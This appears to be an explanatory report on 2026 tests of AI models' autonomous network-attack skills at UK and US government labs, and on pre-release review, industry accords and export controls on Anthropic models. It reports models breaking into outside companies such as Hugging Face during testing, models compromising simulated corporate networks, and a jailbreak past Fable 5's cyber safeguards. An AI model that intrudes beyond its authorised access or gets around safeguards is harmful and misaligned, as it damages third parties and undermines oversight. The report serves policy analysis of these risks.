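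Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The failure is weak evidence about its skill with such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, vulnerable and weakly defended business systems by itself, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI did not claim to know how the model would do against a well-defended system.

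Within weeks Anthropic gave AISI a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, from a second company, also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The change between checkpoints complicates any system of testing before release, because a model can improve while its name stays the same. An official who reads that AISI has tested "Mythos Preview" also needs to know which version it tested and when.

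### Zero Energy

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports at second hand that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

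The designers planned a route through The Last Ones but deliberately left none in Zero Energy, whose network they divided into separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated defences on individual machines. To succeed, a model had to recover a particular administrator's credential from the research area. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints. It ran the tests without an internet connection and monitored the models to keep them within bounds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

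On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that OpenAI's two newest models had solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

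| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed successfully | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Average of 16 of 32 steps |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Average of 22 of 32 steps |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None | Stuck in the office-computing part |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | 6 of 10 | |
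| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | 3 of 10 | First model to finish |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median 42.6 hours and $429; a fault cut short a twelfth run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours and $168 |

OpenAI released the two Astra models only a couple of months apart, yet the median time fell by almost two-thirds.

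The models also surprised AISI by working in a way it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Clarke reports that in April the NCSC's Richard Horne had said AI was not yet a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks" and only exposed more vulnerabilities. If that was his main reason for not being alarmed, it looks weaker after December.

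A misconfigured router in the test also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach, although they still had no login credentials. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says this amounted to starting from "assumed compromise". The error weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened network, since they never had to get through its outer layer. It probably does less damage to the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same head start and still failed. AISI plans to test the next version starting both outside and inside the network.

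The simulation differed from reality in other ways. Zero Energy had no security staff to notice an intruder, AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no patches from September 2026 or later, all of which made the attack easier. But the range also lacked the careless employees and forgotten old servers that usually help real intruders. AISI regards its results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve them.

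Irregular, a private company that evaluates models for developers, was less impressed by GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's findings are compatible with the Zero Energy result, partly because "hardened" has no standard meaning and partly because Zero Energy did not test evasion. The evasion scores suggest that the models improved much more at getting through defences than at staying unnoticed.

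Irregular's results also show why AISI keeps having to build new ranges. On Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. Those scores are too close to reveal how much the models differed on Zero Energy, where one always succeeded and the other never did.

### What ten or twelve runs can prove

Each run on a range can take many hours, so AISI does only a few, and luck affects the totals. A model with a true success rate of 50% on The Last Ones would still finish three or fewer of ten runs about 17% of the time, so a model that scores 3 out of 10 may have a true rate well above 30%.

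Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The first interval excludes any rate so low that three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and any rate so high that three or fewer would be equally rare.

These two intervals overlap a great deal, so the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint may have been much better at The Last Ones or hardly better at all. The two versions finished nine of 20 runs between them. If those nine successes had been distributed at random, the newer version would have got at least six of them about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never finished, is further evidence that it had improved, but these results don't establish that the model's hacking success doubled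 in a month.

Twelve successes out of twelve are much more informative. A model with success rate *p* succeeds twelve times in a row with probability *p*¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.78. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is at least about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the bound is about 76%. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that the three failures among its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 would all be Sol's at random is 1 in 455.

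These figures are valid only if the runs are independent, and they apply only to the network that AISI built. Another hundred successes on Zero Energy would push the lower bound close to 100% but would provide almost no new evidence about success on a different company's network. AISI would need to test more networks to get that evidence.

### Advice without a veto

The NCSC is probably the most direct user of AISI's results. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British business networks on their own. He based this on the test and on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also told organisations, many of which were already behind on earlier advice, to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

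Liz Kendall, the cabinet minister who oversees AISI, used the results in a similar way in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026. She cited AISI's finding on Mythos Preview and asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse their response to an incident and consider insurance, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She also wrote that AISI had found frontier capabilities to be doubling every four months. That figure refers only to the length of self-contained tasks that models complete 80% of the time on a small budget, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

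TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister had the findings published in December before a speech on 30 November, in which he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. AISI doesn't tell ministers where to draw that line. DSIT said AISI's first trends report was not meant to make policy recommendations. Not making recommendations probably helps AISI keep the trust of both developers and ministers, but it means that a striking result doesn't trigger any particular response.

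Developers get the results under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company's work with the two institutes led to stronger safeguards and the rapid repair of flaws in its products. The tests can also help show whether a model has reached a threshold in the developer's own rules. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to a direct test of this, and CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI saw the models' behaviour as support for OpenAI's judgement that both had reached the level. Once a developer has promised precautions at some threshold, an outside measurement makes it harder to deny that a model has crossed it, although the developer sets the threshold and can change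 it.

The developer also decides whether to release a model. According to Diario TI, AISI spent four days (10–13 November) testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. The public learned of the Zero Energy results about two weeks later. OpenAI replied that the released version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and that users need additional vetting for broader access. This may well be adequate, but AISI could not have delayed the release if it had disagreed.

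In spring 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticised this arrangement, arguing that outside testing achieves little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no obligation to listen to them. The British government has so far relied on appeals to developers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told them they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the accompanying measures contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

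A legal power to block releases would give AISI's findings more force, but it could also reduce AISI's access to models. The companies, which are mostly American, give AISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, and AISI can embarrass them but has no power to stop a release. Some might share less with a regulator. Britain could make testing a condition of sale there, but it might then get the models late, after attackers elsewhere had begun to use them. AISI's present access also depends on the American government. AISI regained early access to major American models only in the autumn, after an American bar on foreign testers. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that AISI's new evaluations followed work with the American government as well as the developers.

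## The American review of models before release

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to notify the government when they trained a very large model. Less than seventeen months later, he signed an order that invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The Congressional Research Service points out that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the revoked one. American officials now test models for hacking skill before release, much as AISI does in Britain, but in the United States the NSA decides which models are skilled enough to matter, using a classified method.

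### How the order came about

In August 2024 the US institute that is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 the centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

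By then some officials had concluded, because of Claude Mythos Preview, that they needed more than this. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. In late April the National Cyber Director's office met with technology and cybersecurity companies, and separately with trade groups, to discuss the security risks of such models. The office was also discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

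Tom's Hardware reports that officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order, and that an early draft would have made review mandatory. By May the draft asked for voluntary access to models up to 90 days before release. Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May, then called off the ceremony while some were still travelling to Washington, according to Fortune (2026). "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He said he did not want to do anything that would stop the United States from leading China in AI, NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports.

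Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, all spoke to Trump in the hours before he cancelled. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that the president "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as "something doomers wanted". The industry was divided, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026).

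Trump signed the order twelve days later, on 2 June, although its opponents had wanted no order at all. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) emphasises how much narrower it had become, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Both descriptions can be fair, because one short edit made a large difference. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the most significant change was cutting the review period from 90 days to 30, after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases.

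They probably had less influence on the choice of a voluntary scheme, since the May draft was already voluntary. An executive order also couldn't easily have created a mandatory one. As Just Security explains, the president would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute to rely on, and the order cites no such statute.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA to set up the review within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST, whose centre already tested models under its own agreements.

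The agencies develop and maintain a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The section mentions no other danger, so the process would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The agencies use the benchmark to set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term, so the scope of the scheme depends on where they set that level. They would also have to raise it regularly if the NSA wanted to review only exceptional models. The time horizons AISI measured for cyber tasks were doubling every few months, so most new frontier models might by the following spring reach a level that only one or two had reached in August.

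The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. This wording is slightly loose because the sentence before it in the original text is about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director decides only where the threshold is. In practice the director, who sets the secret threshold and whose agency helps run the test, presumably also decides which models have crossed it.

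A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get a capable model before the general public or instead of the public. The access comes with conditions that protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.

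Many reports describe this as 30 days before *public* release, including EDUCAUSE and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The two readings can differ by weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a dozen banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could have the model from 1 September under the order's text, but only from 2 October under the common description, a day after the first group received it. The order's version gives officials a chance to advise on who should be in that group. It does not clearly cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases a model straight to the public. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also offer only three days' access and still be taking part.

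Developers can also work with the government to select the trusted partners, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes, and does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The Pentagon had recently given some grounds for that worry by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

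Under the last part of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government therefore cannot use section 3 to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But the clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

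Models don't pass or fail this review. If the NSA finds that a model can break into well-defended networks, it can warn other agencies, suggest which companies should get the model first, or ask the developer to wait. It may also want to use the model itself. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the main use of the arrangement is to give the government a head start in attack and defence. This seems right, because a month's notice is very useful to an agency with networks to protect, even if it can't stop the release.

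The Congressional Research Service says the review could still miss something important if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the period is too short to find the risks. It adds that the review could create a new target for spies, because federal systems would hold sensitive details of several companies' models. The order provided no new money, so the agencies have to build and maintain the benchmark from existing budgets.

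### The framework of August 2026

The order left the practical terms to a "voluntary framework", which the agencies were to design with developers. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and the administration was now talking to "many more" companies.

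The next day the White House held staff-level meetings with the industry. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies attended, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google. The White House announced no agreements afterwards. Forlini's sources said the companies had reviewed the "current draft" and raised the possibility of another event, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that the framework was complete. Perhaps the text was final but the companies had not yet agreed to use it.

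On the same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to show the framework only to participating companies. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which should contain more ordinary terms, such as how officials must handle a company's model and what they may disclose about it. Many observers had therefore expected to read it. The White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material to the world merely because it was unclassified.

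The companies and officials discussed open-source models at the meetings on 4 August, though Axios' sources did not say what they concluded. These models are a difficult case for the framework because a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't later restrict them to trusted partners. According to Semafor, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the review would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. If so, the framework would not cover the Chinese models that mostly powered the attackers' copies of ARTEX.

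The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner's unanswered questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain because of the ban that had shut AISI out until the autumn.

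### Which models has the government reviewed?

The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out while the agencies were still writing the framework. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as saying it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light".

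OpenAI showed the model first to the government, then to selected partners, then to the public, which follows the sequence in section 3 quite closely. Section 3 does not mention requests to postpone a public launch, but one such request delayed this launch by 13 days. The Center for American Progress, which is critical of the administration, thinks the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI did not say it felt threatened.

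Google provides a milder example. On 21 July it said it had made 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release, Forlini reports.

Both cases came before the framework was complete, so they show how officials and companies improvised a review, and later reviews may have worked differently. Outsiders can't easily check, because the order does not require the NSA to name the models it considers covered, and developers do not have to disclose that they took part. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House told NIST's centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and to send the results through internal channels instead. If that is correct, the public may learn more about American models from AISI in London than from the American government.

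### The White House Accord

In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported three intrusions by its own models. A review just before release could not have prevented these intrusions, because they happened while the developers were still testing the models. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks developers to control the risk of such intrusions during testing themselves.

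Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting, is not among them. The accord takes up a single page, plus signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

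1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
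3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the internet and starts to probe a stranger's server. The first layer should detect and stop it. If the monitoring software was misconfigured, the internal team or the auditor should have noticed beforehand, and the board committee should hear about it either way. None of the four layers includes telling the server's owner, the government or the public.

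The accord is broader than the June order in some respects. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, and it applies during training, whereas section 3 concentrates on the weeks before release. Like European law, it places responsibility on the developer, but it is not a law and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

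The accord's effect will depend largely on the auditors. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the controls, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an undemanding auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the audits more consistent. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

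The companies said they would carry out the commitments whether or not a law required them, and that it might "make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. Crowell & Moring compares the accord to the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. The firm sees a change of direction since June, when the president ordered a government review of frontier models. But the accord did not cancel that review, and the two could work together, with the NSA examining a finished model and a private auditor examining the company that built it. Neither the NSA nor the auditor could stop a release under these arrangements.

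### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Its formal task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead of the world in AI. Jay Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Crowell & Moring, they are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies before writing their 120-day report.

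The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had just designed the review of frontier models. None of the four runs any of these agencies, although Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. The announcement gave the force no power to test models or delay their release, but its report could recommend that the government keep the voluntary review, replace it with a legal requirement or rely on the companies' own audits.

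## Capable models as controlled technology: export orders and restricted access

Executive Order 14409 allows the American government to ask, but not require, a developer to hold a model back. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an older power to order Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone that evening. Officials were treating a model with strong hacking skill rather like an advanced chip, as something so useful to an enemy that the state may decide who gets it.

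### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute that lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain *dual-use* items, meaning goods, software or technology with civilian uses that could also help a foreign military. Usually the department lists an item publicly and names the countries for which exporters need a licence. It can also tell one company by private letter that a particular export needs one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards broader public rules.

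Under the *deemed export* rule, US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, since they could take the knowledge there. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows the controlled plans for a machine to a Brazilian colleague, this counts as an export to Brazil. A company may therefore need a licence before its own foreign staff can do their jobs.

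The case for applying such controls to AI is fairly strong. A model that can find zero-days in major operating systems gives each user some of the ability that intelligence services spend years building. If a hostile service uses the model to find flaws in a power grid, nobody can take that knowledge back, so any restriction has to come before it gets access. A model on the developer's servers is also easier to control than most software. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) that American attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s generally failed. But people could copy encryption programs, whereas Anthropic's customers never had a copy of the model. Girnus had little sympathy for Anthropic, which he thought had spent months describing its product as a munition.

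The Biden administration tried a narrower control in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also restricted exports of the *weights* (parameters) of the most powerful models, those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Open-weight models were exempt. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the rule covered weights and not models as such. For example, a company would have needed permission to send the weights to a data centre in India, but not to let a customer in India use the model on a server in Virginia.

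In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The rule is therefore a weak precedent. It showed that officials could treat part of a model as controlled technology, but the control was never tested in practice or in court.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to examine both before release.

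On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told American officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent much of 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

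The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including by deemed export. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

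Anthropic and most reporters took the order to cover every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. It may have been slightly narrower, because "foreign person" in export regulations normally excludes permanent residents of the United States. The distinction made no practical difference that night, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It suspended both models for all customers, and users lost access by about 10 pm. Its older models stayed available.

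The order also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic account. If an American firm had built Fable 5 into its sales software and a Canadian employee used that software to draft a letter, the request would go to a controlled model, which might count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every such connection, including ones that switch automatically to the newest model.

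### Why the government acted, according to each side

The administration says it tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the problem, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government issued the order reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

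Officials also thought that Anthropic should have known what was at stake. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had described this release as the first test of the June executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). One official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to Politico's reporting as relayed by We Got This Covered. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* first reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already gained access to the model, though it is unclear how officials learned this.

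Anthropic's account of the same day is quite different. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. At 1 pm on the Friday, the source said, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. People close to the company also told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

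Anthropic also disputed that the problem was serious. It said that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models already on the market, including some of its own and a Chinese one, could do the same things. It argued that no frontier developer could release a new model under the standard the government had applied. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source said Anthropic did act on real concerns, and pointed to an earlier case in which it revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

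The accounts conflict most directly on whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem, but both sides may be describing the same phone calls. If one side thinks a matter is urgent and the other keeps explaining why it isn't, the first will probably take that as a refusal. Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the problem was. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. However, Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself and had a large financial stake in the result. Chinese access would have been a much better reason for the order than the bypass, but the government published no evidence of it at the time.

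Some observers suspected that the order stemmed from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had applied its supply chain label to the company after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or was just extreme caution about national security.

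### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the department then lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, about 18 days after the shutdown.

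In his letter lifting the requirement, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and to report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic listed its own commitments in more detail:

- Government partners will get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards as well. Anthropic's staff will work beside the testers.
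- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set aside computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a stricter filter for Fable 5, which interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one did. According to the company, NIST's centre tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought so of the old ones too, it is unclear why the model had to be unavailable for 18 days.

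Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. A jailbreak that only unlocks things a weaker public model already does gets a low score on the first criterion, however easy it is to use. If both sides had accepted such a scale in June, they would at least have had a common measure for their dispute.

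The government banned all foreign users from Fable 5, then lifted the ban in return for better safeguards and earlier access for itself. None of the published terms restricts foreign use. In effect, the government used export control as leverage over a developer. This worked quickly but hurt many customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing in Mondaq, found the use of both novel in several ways.

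Their first doubt was whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint fits because it is information for making a machine, but Lutnick did not identify the item that Fable 5 is information for. The definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and is very unlikely to refer to models like Fable 5.

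A more serious problem for the government is that using a model remotely may not be an export at all. A customer in Paris sends a question and gets text back, while the model stays in the United States. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the bureau doesn't have it yet. If they are right, the order did not lawfully cover most of what Anthropic was doing.

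The order's breadth is also hard to justify. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, whatever they wanted the model for. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported capabilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services. That worry doesn't obviously extend to private citizens of allied countries such as Canada.

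An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. The department lifted the controls before July, so the court may never rule on the challenge. Without a ruling, other developers would have to guess whether they could face similar controls. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, but applying that threshold requires knowing exactly what Mythos can do.

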